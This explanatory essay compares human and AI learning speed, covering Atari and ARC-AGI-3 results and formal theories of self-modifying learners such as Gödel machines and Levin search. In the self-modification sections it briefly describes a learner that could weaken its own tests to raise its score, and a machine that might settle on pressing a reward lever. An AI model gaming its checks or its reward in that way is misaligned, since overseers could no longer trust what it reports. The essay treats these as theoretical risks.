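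At first the monkeys learned each pair gradually. After hundreds of problems of the same kind, they chose correctly on the second trial with a new pair more than 90% of the time. They had learned a procedure, which was to choose the same object again if it had led to food and otherwise switch. One trial is the fewest any learner could need, because nothing before it shows where the food is.

People can change how they learn more deliberately by choosing better ways to study. Schmidt and Bjork (1992) argue that common ideas about how and when to practise, which shaped training in schools, industry and the military, are incomplete at best and sometimes wrong. For example, methods that produce quick gains during a session may produce less lasting learning. Roediger and Karpicke demonstrated this in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), where students either read a passage repeatedly or read it once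 and then tried several times to recall it. After five minutes, the rereaders remembered 83% and the students who had tested themselves remembered 71%. After a week, the rereaders remembered 40% and the self-testers 61%.

Self-testing therefore raised what students retained after a week by about half, and it works for many kinds of material. This is a real improvement, but a modest one compared with the forecasts in the previous section. The experiment also shows how learners can misjudge their own methods, since a student who compared the two methods after five minutes would have kept the one that worked less well over a week.

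Attempts to raise general learning ability have gone less well. Psychologists call it far transfer when training on one task improves performance on very different tasks. The student who learned to repeat 79 digits, for example, did not show it. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as running times. When the researchers gave him letters instead, his span fell back to about six. He had developed a method for remembering digits but had not enlarged his working memory, the small store that holds information in mind for a few seconds.

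Larger studies have found the same pattern. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses of working-memory training, video games, music and chess. People improved on tasks similar to those they had practised, but the average effect on very different tasks was close to zero after correcting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

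Schooling is a partial exception. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ scores by one to five points. A year of school is far longer and more varied than a course of memory exercises, which may be why it has a larger effect. But an IQ score doesn't directly measure how fast someone learns, and part of the gain could come from knowledge and practice that help with the test.

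School also provides the most useful kind of transfer, which comes from the content people learn. Reading helps a person learn history, law and chemistry, and algebra helps with physics and economics. These skills apply to many subjects without changing the brain's basic way of learning, and they take years to acquire.

### Which limits are biological?

The brain and body set some of the limits on human learning. Working memory holds only a few items, people forget, and they tire. Ericsson and colleagues estimated that people can sustain about four hours of deliberate practice a day. At that rate, 10,000 hours take almost seven years. A learner that needed just as many hours but never rested would finish in about 14 months. People also can't copy a skill from one brain to another, so every new violinist has to start from the beginning.

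Other limits come from the task and would apply to any learner. A farmer testing a new crop rotation, for example, has to wait a season for each result. Random outcomes also slow learning, because it takes many observations to tell a small real effect from luck.

The number of examples people need is harder to assign to either side. Harlow's monkeys reached a minimum that we can calculate, but nobody knows the minimum for learning chess or fractions. The students in Koedinger's data needed seven attempts, but they had human memories, particular lessons and a lot of earlier schooling, so we can't infer how few attempts a better learner would need.

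## How does AI compare with people at learning a new task?

A computer can fit years of play into a day, so AI systems often master a game in less time than a person would need, but usually after far more practice. For most of the past decade, people needed much less practice than machines to learn an unfamiliar game. In 2026, a language model needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player in a set of new puzzle games, but it started with far more training than anyone could get through in a lifetime.

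### Atari and chess

Researchers adopted Atari video games as a test of reinforcement learning because they could try one algorithm on dozens of very different games. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) asked people to spend at least 15 minutes playing one of four games they had never tried. The players knew at the start which keys worked, but not what the keys did or how to score.

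The paper compares these players with a neural network that estimates how many points each possible action will eventually bring. In all four games, people took only a few minutes to beat the network's score after 115 hours of play. They also beat its final score, after 920 hours, in Frostbite and Venture, but the network finished ahead in Amidar and Stargunner. In three of the four games, people matched a professional game tester who had practiced for two hours, although this comparison favors them slightly because it uses each person's best score so far but the tester's average.

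Tsividis and colleagues call the comparison with the network's early scores unfair, because people start the game with a working visual system, while the network has to learn to process images.

A learner that needs a huge amount of practice can still learn in a short time. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started with random moves and the rules of chess and then played against itself. After 4 hours it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. By the end of its 9 hours of training, it had played 44 million games.

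AlphaZero learned that quickly because it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network. A single chip would have needed about five years to play as many games. For Go, AlphaZero used 21 million games. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional playing five games a day would take 11,500 years to play that many. In the earlier formula for wall-clock time, n was enormous, but t was a few seconds and p was in the thousands. This works because a computer can simulate chess exactly.

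AlphaZero used the same general learning algorithm for every game, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each one, starting from random weights. The 44 million games of chess therefore did not help it learn Go.

Other researchers tried to reduce the amount of practice an agent needs. The Atari 100K benchmark gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. At normal speed, that is 111 minutes per game, about as long as the human tester practised. A score of 0% matches random play, and 100% matches the tester. In 2021, Ye and colleagues reported a median score of 109% for EfficientZero, an agent that learns to predict how the game will respond and uses the predictions to plan. It beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games.

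Two years later, in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) reached human level without such planning, as measured by the average of the middle half of their agent's results across all games. The agent needed at most a sixteenth of the practice that well-known earlier agents of its type had needed, partly because it made eight learning updates for every step of play, whereas the original Atari network made one update every four steps. It took about 6 hours on one graphics chip to learn from 111 minutes of play, so it matched the tester's amount of practice but took longer overall.

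Both papers report averages, which hide some poor results. The best of the four agents compared in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) gets only about 15% of the way from random play to the tester's score in Alien, and 16% in Amidar. The older network beat people at Amidar after 920 hours, so such systems can learn the game, but they can't yet learn it well in two hours.

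### What people know before they start

People need little practice partly because they already know a lot. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game to measure how much this knowledge helps. The player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. They then made versions that hid or contradicted what players would normally assume, and gave each version to 120 new people without explaining the goal.

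| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes |
| Background textures hide where one can walk or climb | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 minutes |
| Textures hide the layout, and platforms and ladders no longer look alike | 7.6 minutes |
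| Decoy blocks hide which things are objects | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these visual clues are missing | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. But knowing that keys open doors mattered less than two general assumptions: that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Without any of the visual clues, people took eleven times as long and moved almost at random. The true slowdown was probably larger, because many players gave up before finishing.

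Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller version of the game, since the full game was too hard for it. In one early comparison, people finished a small game with about 3,000 key inputs, while the agent needed about 4 million. Changing how the game looked doubled the number of inputs people needed but made little difference to the agent. In later tests, the agent slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, which made it take nearly twice as many steps. Dubey and colleagues think this is because its network has a built-in assumption that similar patterns mean similar things. The agent therefore had an inductive bias too, but its assumptions were much weaker than a person's.

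Prior knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Removing the visual clues made people eleven times slower, while the agent needed more than a thousand times as many inputs as people did. But the two figures come from different games, and the players in the hardest version still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

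Tsividis and colleagues had found a weaker effect of specific knowledge. They blurred the birds, fish and other animals in Frostbite so that players could not identify them, and first-game scores did not change significantly. But the water, ice floes and igloos were still easy to recognise, and recognising a bird doesn't help much because birds in this game push the player around. Information about the game itself helped far more. Players who read the manual averaged 1,848 points in their first game, compared with 356 for those who did not. Those who watched someone else play for under a minute and a half scored 1,144, a level that other players took about five minutes to reach.

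People's assumptions can also mislead them. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. People walked straight to the princess, which ended the game, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Learning from a prompt

Like people, large language models bring prior knowledge to a new task, and they can pick up some tasks from a few examples. Suppose a prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, lists "3 → 7, 5 → 11, 8 → 17" and ends with "10 →". A capable model will continue with 21, having picked up the rule of doubling and adding one. Its weights don't change. The examples affect its answer through the network's internal activity as it processes the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3.

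The model retains what it learns in this way only while the text remains available to it. A new conversation starts from the same weights, so the model cannot use the earlier examples unless a person or program supplies them again.

A language model can continue a sequence that doubles and adds one after only three examples, and it answers in seconds. But this ability comes from training on vast amounts of text, where predicting the next word often means picking up a pattern from earlier in the same document. Training therefore acts somewhat like an outer loop, and reading the prompt like an inner loop. It is also hard to tell whether the model has worked out a new rule or recognised an old one, since such sequences surely appear many times in its training data.

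Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. They hear 2 to 7 million words a year, according to an estimate used by the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. That is fewer than 100 million words by age 12. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is more than 100,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old has heard.

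Comparing the number of words a model and a child learn from exaggerates the difference in their learning ability. A child also learns by seeing, touching and moving things and by getting answers from other people, and has a brain shaped by evolution. The model also learns about law, chemistry and programming in many languages, which no 12-year-old has done. Still, nobody has trained a model to use language as well as a 12-year-old from only the words that a child hears. The model does take less time, since a large training run lasts weeks or months on thousands of chips, while the child takes 12 years.

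### ARC-AGI-3

Chess and Atari games are poor tests of how language models learn something new, because the models' training data contains so much about both. To try to avoid this problem, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, invented 135 games and kept 110 of them private (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to work as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. These ideas are close to the assumptions that mattered most in Dubey's experiments.

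Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation uses this standard when it reports that people can solve 100% of the games. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula that the official scoring program uses for each completed level:

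level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is roughly the median number among first-time human players who completed the level. An unfinished level scores zero. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, so a model that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The baseline is tougher than an average over all testers would be, because it leaves out those who failed the level.

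When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The formula squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so this rise does not mean that models became 125 times better at learning. A model that cuts its actions from ten times the human number to the human number raises its score from 1% to 100%. A score of 62.7% could come from finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or from playing some levels efficiently and failing others. ARC Prize has found that the best models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so failed levels probably account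 for most of the missing points.

### Why the same model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, programs that pass information between the model and the game. They differ in what information the model can keep from one move to the next.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps | Notes that it chooses to write | Its internal reasoning, with long histories condensed |
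| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Score with reasoning effort set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, whereas the Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did so too. That comparison combines the effects of a better model and better memory. Memory alone can have a large effect. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the gain came from letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and condense its history.

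The right figure for comparing one model with another is 62.7%. It is less clear which figure to use when comparing a model with people, since no human tester had to forget their reasoning after every move. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all customers and weren't developed for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge about the games.

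With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that models would still need to explore more than people, even in games they could solve. At least one AI system can now learn these games in fewer actions than the typical successful person.

AI costs more than people on these games. The best Provider Adapter run cost about $340 per game, assuming it covered each of the 55 games in the test set once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one solved. The scores ignore time, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points.

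Researchers disagree about what held the earlier models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception limits scores more than planning does. If so, a low score could partly reflect trouble seeing the grid. The ARC Prize Foundation had concluded that perception was not the obstacle. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games, so it could evidently read that game's grid. In another game it scored 0% with or without the harness, so the first result doesn't show that it could perceive every game well enough.

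### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores leave out

ARC-AGI-3 counts a model's actions in the game but not its earlier training. Chollet's definition of intelligence would count both, as priors and experience. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of their recent models' training resembled these games. The ARC Prize Foundation warned in its paper that developers could generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on them. It believes something like this happened, by accident or on purpose, with its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Gemini 3, for example, the model used the benchmark's usual colour for each number, although the prompt had not mentioned colours.

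The same doubt applies to the newer scores. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. The Decoder reports that the model's gain over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness game before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his tests can't show what data Anthropic used. Such practice, like the training Harlow gave his monkeys, can make a learner faster at one family of tasks without necessarily helping with others.

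ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and clear endings, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Random results therefore don't slow learning in these games the way they do in many real tasks.

The scores also don't measure what a self-modifying learner could do. The models learned each game in context, with fixed weights and a learning process that their developers had already trained. Astra came closest to changing how it worked in a separate test, where it could write and run its own code. It built maps, planners and search programs, and in one maze game it added tools as guards and patrols appeared. But it made these tools for particular games, and ARC Prize did not test whether building them helped Astra learn the next game faster.

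## What do formal models of self-modifying learners guarantee?

A system that rewrites its own learning algorithm needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Formal models define that test precisely enough to support mathematical proofs. One algorithm, for example, takes at most about five times as long to solve any well-defined problem as the fastest method that has a proof of its correctness and speed. That bound excludes a fixed delay that could be far longer than the age of the universe.

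### Undoing changes that do not pay off

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis extended genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by mutating and recombining the more successful ones. Programmers normally fix the rules for mutation and recombination, but in Schmidhuber's version evolution could improve those rules as well as the programs.

According to Ren and colleagues, Schmidhuber also used the thesis to criticise EURISKO, the early program that revised its own rules of thumb, because it depended on its user to interpret the results and remove unhelpful rules. A learner that works alone has to judge its own changes, and the value of a change may become clear only after later changes have built on it.

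Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, dealt with this problem by measuring reward over long periods. Their success-story algorithm keeps a change only while the learner has earned reward faster since that change than since the earlier surviving ones. It works with a stack, a list in which the newest entry is always the first to come off:

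1. Before the learner changes itself, the algorithm records the time, the total reward so far and the old settings, and puts this record on top of the stack.
2. At each later check, it calculates the average reward per hour since the start and since each recorded change, always up to the present.
3. These averages have to rise from the oldest record to the newest.
4. If they do not, the algorithm takes the newest record off the stack, restores the old settings and checks again. It stops when the averages are in order or the stack is empty.

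Suppose a learner earns 1 unit of reward an hour for 100 hours and then makes change A. It earns 2 units an hour for the next 100 hours, makes change B, and earns 1.5 units an hour for 100 more. A check at hour 300 gives these figures:

| Period | Reward | Hours | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the start | 450 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Since change A | 350 | 200 | 1.75 |
| Since change B | 150 | 100 | 1.5 |

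The average since B is lower than the average since A, so the algorithm undoes B. It keeps A because 1.75 is more than 1.5.

After each check, every surviving change has been followed by faster reward, but this doesn't prove that the change caused the improvement. If the task became harder and the learner earned only 0.25 units an hour for the next 200 hours, average reward since the start and since A would both be 1.0 units an hour at hour 500. The algorithm would then undo A as well, even if A had helped throughout. A useless change can also survive because the task became easier. The guarantee covers only the past, and it sets no limit on how long the learner will take to find a good change.

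### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will be useful. It relies on this proof instead of measurement. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine.

A solver deals with the outside world, and it can be any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. A proof searcher runs alongside the solver and looks for a rewrite together with a proof of its value. The proofs start from axioms, statements that the machine takes for granted, which describe:

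- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the machine's starting code, including the proof searcher itself;
- the environment, as far as the designers know how it responds;
- the utility, usually the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

The machine makes a rewrite once it has proved that

expected reward if it switches now > expected reward if it keeps running its present code

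Suppose the machine earns 10 units of reward an hour. A rewrite would take 5 hours, during which the machine would earn nothing, and would then raise the rate to 12. With 100 hours left, the rewrite yields 95 × 12 = 1,140 units, compared with 1,000 without it, so the machine adopts it. With 20 hours left, it yields 15 × 12 = 180 units, compared with 200, so the machine does not adopt it. The rewrite increases total reward only if more than 30 hours remain.

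The present code also keeps searching, so the machine has to allow for better rewrites it may find later. Suppose it has 100 hours left and can prove that 10 more hours of search will produce a different 5-hour rewrite, worth 15 units an hour. Waiting yields 100 + 85 × 15 = 1,375 units, compared with 1,140 from making the first rewrite now. Making both rewrites in turn would yield only 1,320, so the machine waits.

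Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows from this comparison. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for whatever its searcher would produce later. The rewrite is "globally optimal" only in this sense, and a far better program may exist that the searcher would never have found.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will learn anything. If pressing one lever forever earned the most reward, the machine might delete its proof searcher and press the lever. It acquires many skills only if its utility function rewards them and it can prove that a rewrite will help.

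Some improvements are much easier for a Gödel machine to prove than others. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to make. The machine can prove that this is worthwhile without calculating its exact value, because the axioms describe the code completely. It is harder to prove that a learning rule that needs fewer examples is worthwhile, since its value depends on tasks the machine has not yet seen. A Gödel machine might therefore improve its speed more easily than its sample efficiency.

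### Searching through every program

The machine still has to find its proofs. Schmidhuber suggests starting with a version of Levin search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin search applies to problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as factoring a large number.

Levin search tries every possible program but gives short programs more time. A program that is l bits long gets a share of 2⁻ˡ of the running time, so each extra bit halves its share. In practice, the search works in rounds. It runs each program up to a time limit proportional to its share, and if none succeeds, it doubles the limits and starts again. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the resulting bound:

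search time ≤ 2ˡ × the time the successful program needs, including the check

The factor 2ˡ does not depend on the size of the problem. Computer scientists often ignore such constant factors because they want to know how fast the running time grows as problems get larger. By that standard, Levin search is as good as the best program it could find. But suppose the best program solves a problem in a millisecond. The bound is then about 12 days if the program is 30 bits long, and about 37 million years if it is 60 bits long (less than eight characters of text).

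Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* presents OOPS, a method meant to reduce search time by reusing earlier solutions. OOPS works through a sequence of tasks and permanently stores each successful program. On a new task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent success and half on fresh ones. Both kinds can call stored programs, or copy and edit them. A program can also change the probabilities that guide the rest of its own construction, so OOPS can discover better ways to search.

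Schmidhuber shows that OOPS takes at most about eight times as long as an ideal search that gives each program time in proportion to its probability. Splitting the time in half, doubling the time limits, and resetting the memory after each failed program each add a factor of two. Hardware overhead could raise the total, though he expects it to stay below 100. But the ideal search can be extremely slow, so most of the practical benefit has to come from stored programs that make the next solution shorter. If they shorten a solution from 60 bits to 50, the search takes about a thousandth of the time.

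In Schmidhuber's experiment, OOPS first learned to write any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. This took about 0.3 days on an ordinary computer and produced a simple recursive program, one that calls itself. OOPS then had to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a pile of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Within a few more days, it found a general program that solved the puzzle with up to 30 disks. Solving it with 30 disks takes more than a billion moves. Reusing what it had found on the first task made this search about 1,000 times as fast.

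Here, learning one skill did speed up the search for another. But Schmidhuber chose the first task because it teaches recursion, which the second task needs. OOPS does not generate its own easier practice tasks, and he notes that working through a badly chosen sequence of tasks can take longer than solving the final task alone. He also expects useful pieces of code to become harder to find as more programs accumulate. He argues that real tasks in a series tend to be closely related, as OOPS requires. That seems reasonable for a planned course of training, but less so for a system that has to learn unrelated skills such as chemistry, law and the violin.

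### Hutter's algorithm and the cost of constants

Levin search doesn't help when checking an answer is slow. Hutter's algorithm avoids the checks by looking for proofs that a program always gives the right answer. It starts from an exact description of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and divides its time between three activities:

- 10% goes to listing proofs, in order of length, that some program gives the same answers as the original within a certain time.
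- 10% goes to working out those time limits for the problem at hand.
- 80% goes to running the program with the lowest limit found so far.

For any program p that has such a proof, Hutter shows that

total time ≤ 5 × p's time limit + d × the time needed to calculate that limit + c

where c and d depend on p but not on the size of the problem. As problems grow, the first term usually dominates, which gives the factor of five.

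The constant c covers the time needed to find the proof, and it roughly doubles with each extra bit of proof length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, Hutter's formula gives a c of more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. A computer running a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶.

Hutter uses matrix multiplication as an example. The usual method multiplies two grids of numbers with n rows and n columns in about 2n³ steps. If his algorithm started with this method, and a much faster one existed with a proof of 1,000 bits, the bound would guarantee a benefit only for matrices with roughly 10¹⁰⁰ rows or more. On smaller matrices, the algorithm might only run the usual method, and it would run it more slowly because it restarts repeatedly and spends a fifth of its time on the search.

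A learner that uses the algorithm repeatedly can save the proofs it has found, so it has to search for them only once. Hutter also suggests that better theorem provers could reduce c, since his analysis assumes that the algorithm goes through every proof in turn. He asks whether searching for methods that are fastest on very large problems will usually produce programs that are fast or slow on problems of practical size. His examples suggest slow ones, though he allows that this may be because we are unable to do better.

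Schmidhuber makes the same complaint about constants, quoting Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite". He responds that a Gödel machine, unlike Levin search or Hutter's algorithm, can rewrite its own searcher. Its utility function accounts for all the time it spends, so it can gain by removing huge fixed delays.

But the machine has to find its first useful proof with the searcher it starts with. Suppose this searcher builds its proof-writing programs from 64 equally likely instructions. A program of 20 instructions would then get about one in every 10³⁶ search steps. If the first proof needs such a program, the machine can't speed up the search until that program has produced the proof. Schmidhuber suggests giving the machine generally useful theorems as extra axioms, which would shorten the search because people would have done part of the work in advance.

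### What a machine cannot prove

In 1931, Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine would therefore have to ignore any improvement that it could not prove useful from its axioms. With limited computing power, it also misses improvements whose proofs take too long to find.

Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much better when there is no proof. This is too pessimistic, because people rarely wait for proof. Engineers adopt a new training method when it does well in tests, and machine learning has advanced largely this way. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, also relies on tests instead of proofs.

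A proof is also only as reliable as its axioms. In the earlier example, suppose that 100 hours remain according to the axioms, but the power fails after 20. The machine adopts the rewrite and earns 180 units instead of the 200 it would have earned without it. Designers can reduce this risk by listing many possible environments with their probabilities, but a proof can still mislead if the real environment is not on the list. Inconsistent axioms would be worse, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including that a disastrous rewrite is useful.

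Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the proof system therefore can't prove that Hutter's algorithm always gives the right answer, since such a proof would also prove the system consistent. So the algorithm fails its own test for a trustworthy program, although people can see from outside the system why it works.

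In 2015, Roman Yampolskiy reviewed further limits on self-improving software. Physics limits how much any computer can calculate with a given amount of matter and energy. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding whether any given program has an interesting property, such as being more intelligent than another. It may also be unclear what counts as an improvement, since a rewrite could make a system better at chess and worse at poker.

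These limits differ in how much they matter for speed. The physical limits do not imply that any system is close to reaching them. Schmidhuber had already argued that Rice's theorem matters little in practice, because it covers infinite families of cases, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. The machine can also still prove things about particular programs. Yampolskiy's point about trade-offs is more serious for a system that has to acquire many skills, because its utility function must specify in advance how much each skill is worth.

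### Can a learner change itself until it can no longer learn?

A rewrite can improve a learner's current results while making it worse at learning later. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this conflict the utility-learning tension and prove when it can cause a standard guarantee about learning to fail.

The guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner's repertoire of possible rules is PAC-learnable if some finite number of examples, whatever their source, is enough to bring the learner close to the best rule in the repertoire with high probability. Whether this is possible depends on the repertoire's capacity, which Wang and colleagues measure by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the repertoire can label in every possible way.

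One example is a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. With a polynomial of degree 9, it can fit any labels on 10 points, even ones chosen by coin toss, so a perfect fit to those points is no evidence that it will classify the next one correctly. If the learner can raise the degree whenever this improves its score on the data at hand, each change looks sensible. But without a limit on the degree, no fixed number of examples is always enough to ensure that it classifies new points reliably.

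Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if and only if the combined capacity of all the repertoires the learner could reach by modifying itself is finite. Limiting each repertoire separately is not enough, because their combined capacity may still be unlimited. Changing only the update rule doesn't enlarge the repertoire, so it doesn't break the guarantee in this way, but the learner can still choose an update rule that suits its limited evidence and does badly later.

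Under one proposal, every change must pass two tests. The new version must stay within a capacity limit fixed in advance, and it must reduce the error on separate validation examples by a set margin. Each accepted change then reduces the true error by at least a fixed amount, with high probability. If the true error starts at 30%, the best achievable error is 10%, and each change must remove at least one percentage point, the learner can make at most 20 changes.

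If the formula's unspecified constant is set to 1, a learner with a capacity limit of 100 and 10,000 validation examples must reduce its measured error by roughly 20 percentage points. Lowering this margin to 2 points would take about a million examples. Safe self-modification can therefore be slow even with unlimited computation, because the learner has to gather enough evidence to recognise an improvement.

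The learner also must not be able to edit its own tests, because it might weaken them to get a higher score. A second set of tests could protect the first, but it would need protection too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved this regress. A fixed outside check stops the regress, but then part of the system can't improve itself.

A learner that exceeds the capacity limit loses the guarantee but may still learn. PAC guarantees cover the worst case, and large neural networks often generalise far better than worst-case theory predicts. The proof also assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true of a system that moves from task to task.

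*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to safety. Human feedback can correct a system only if the system learns the right general lesson from it. If self-modification damages the system's ability to generalize, a correction may fix one case but not similar ones. This argument relies on the theorem, so it has the same limits.

### Why the theorems do not give a timetable

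None of these results gives a useful estimate of C, the time a system spends improving how it learns before it benefits. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem holds whether a Gödel machine finds a valuable rewrite in its first hour or never finds one. Wang and colleagues count examples but not running time.

Under the bound for Levin search, a million processors could cut the 37 million years for a 60-bit program to about 37 years, because different processors can test different programs. But every extra bit of program length doubles the time, so a million processors make up for only about 20 bits, or less than three characters of text. Knowledge that shortens the program by 20 bits saves as much time on a single processor.

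Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, made the method usable by supplying such knowledge. They gave short codes to programs built from a few powerful instructions suited to the task. Ren and colleagues argue that language models now play a similar role. Earlier self-modifying systems had to search through low-level code or raw weights, whereas a language model can propose changes that make sense to a programmer. How much time this saves depends on how often the proposals work, which only experiments can measure.

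## How much can a better learning algorithm speed up learning?

A better learning algorithm can learn a skill from fewer examples by using more of the information in each one, or by starting with better assumptions so that it needs less information. The first improvement is limited by how much information the examples contain. Better assumptions can speed up learning a thousandfold or more, but only on tasks that fit them.

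### Why learning needs assumptions

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 could continue with 29 as well as with 5. The formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 when t is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and gives 29 when t is 5. Most people would choose 5 because they assume that simple rules are more likely.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, describes learning without any such assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. A learner has tried six kinds and must predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four possible cases. Any prediction gets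 both kinds right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last. If the four cases are equally likely, the learner is wrong half the time on average.

The theorem generalises this count. If every possible labelling of the cases is equally likely, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on yes-or-no questions about unseen cases. An algorithm that predicts the opposite of every pattern it finds does as well as one that follows them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the same result for questions with more than two answers. Among the rules that fit the data, each answer to an unseen case is equally common.

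The no free lunch theorem doesn't rule out large gains in practice, because its premise already makes learning impossible. It assumes that all labellings are equally likely, so the cases a learner has seen contain no information about the others. Almost all of those labellings also have no pattern. With 1,000 yes-or-no cases, fewer than one labelling in 10²⁹ has a description even 10% shorter than the full list of answers. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a general preference for simple rules is enough to do well on all problems that have such a pattern. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), real problems share a lot of structure, and the assumptions built into neural networks suit it well.

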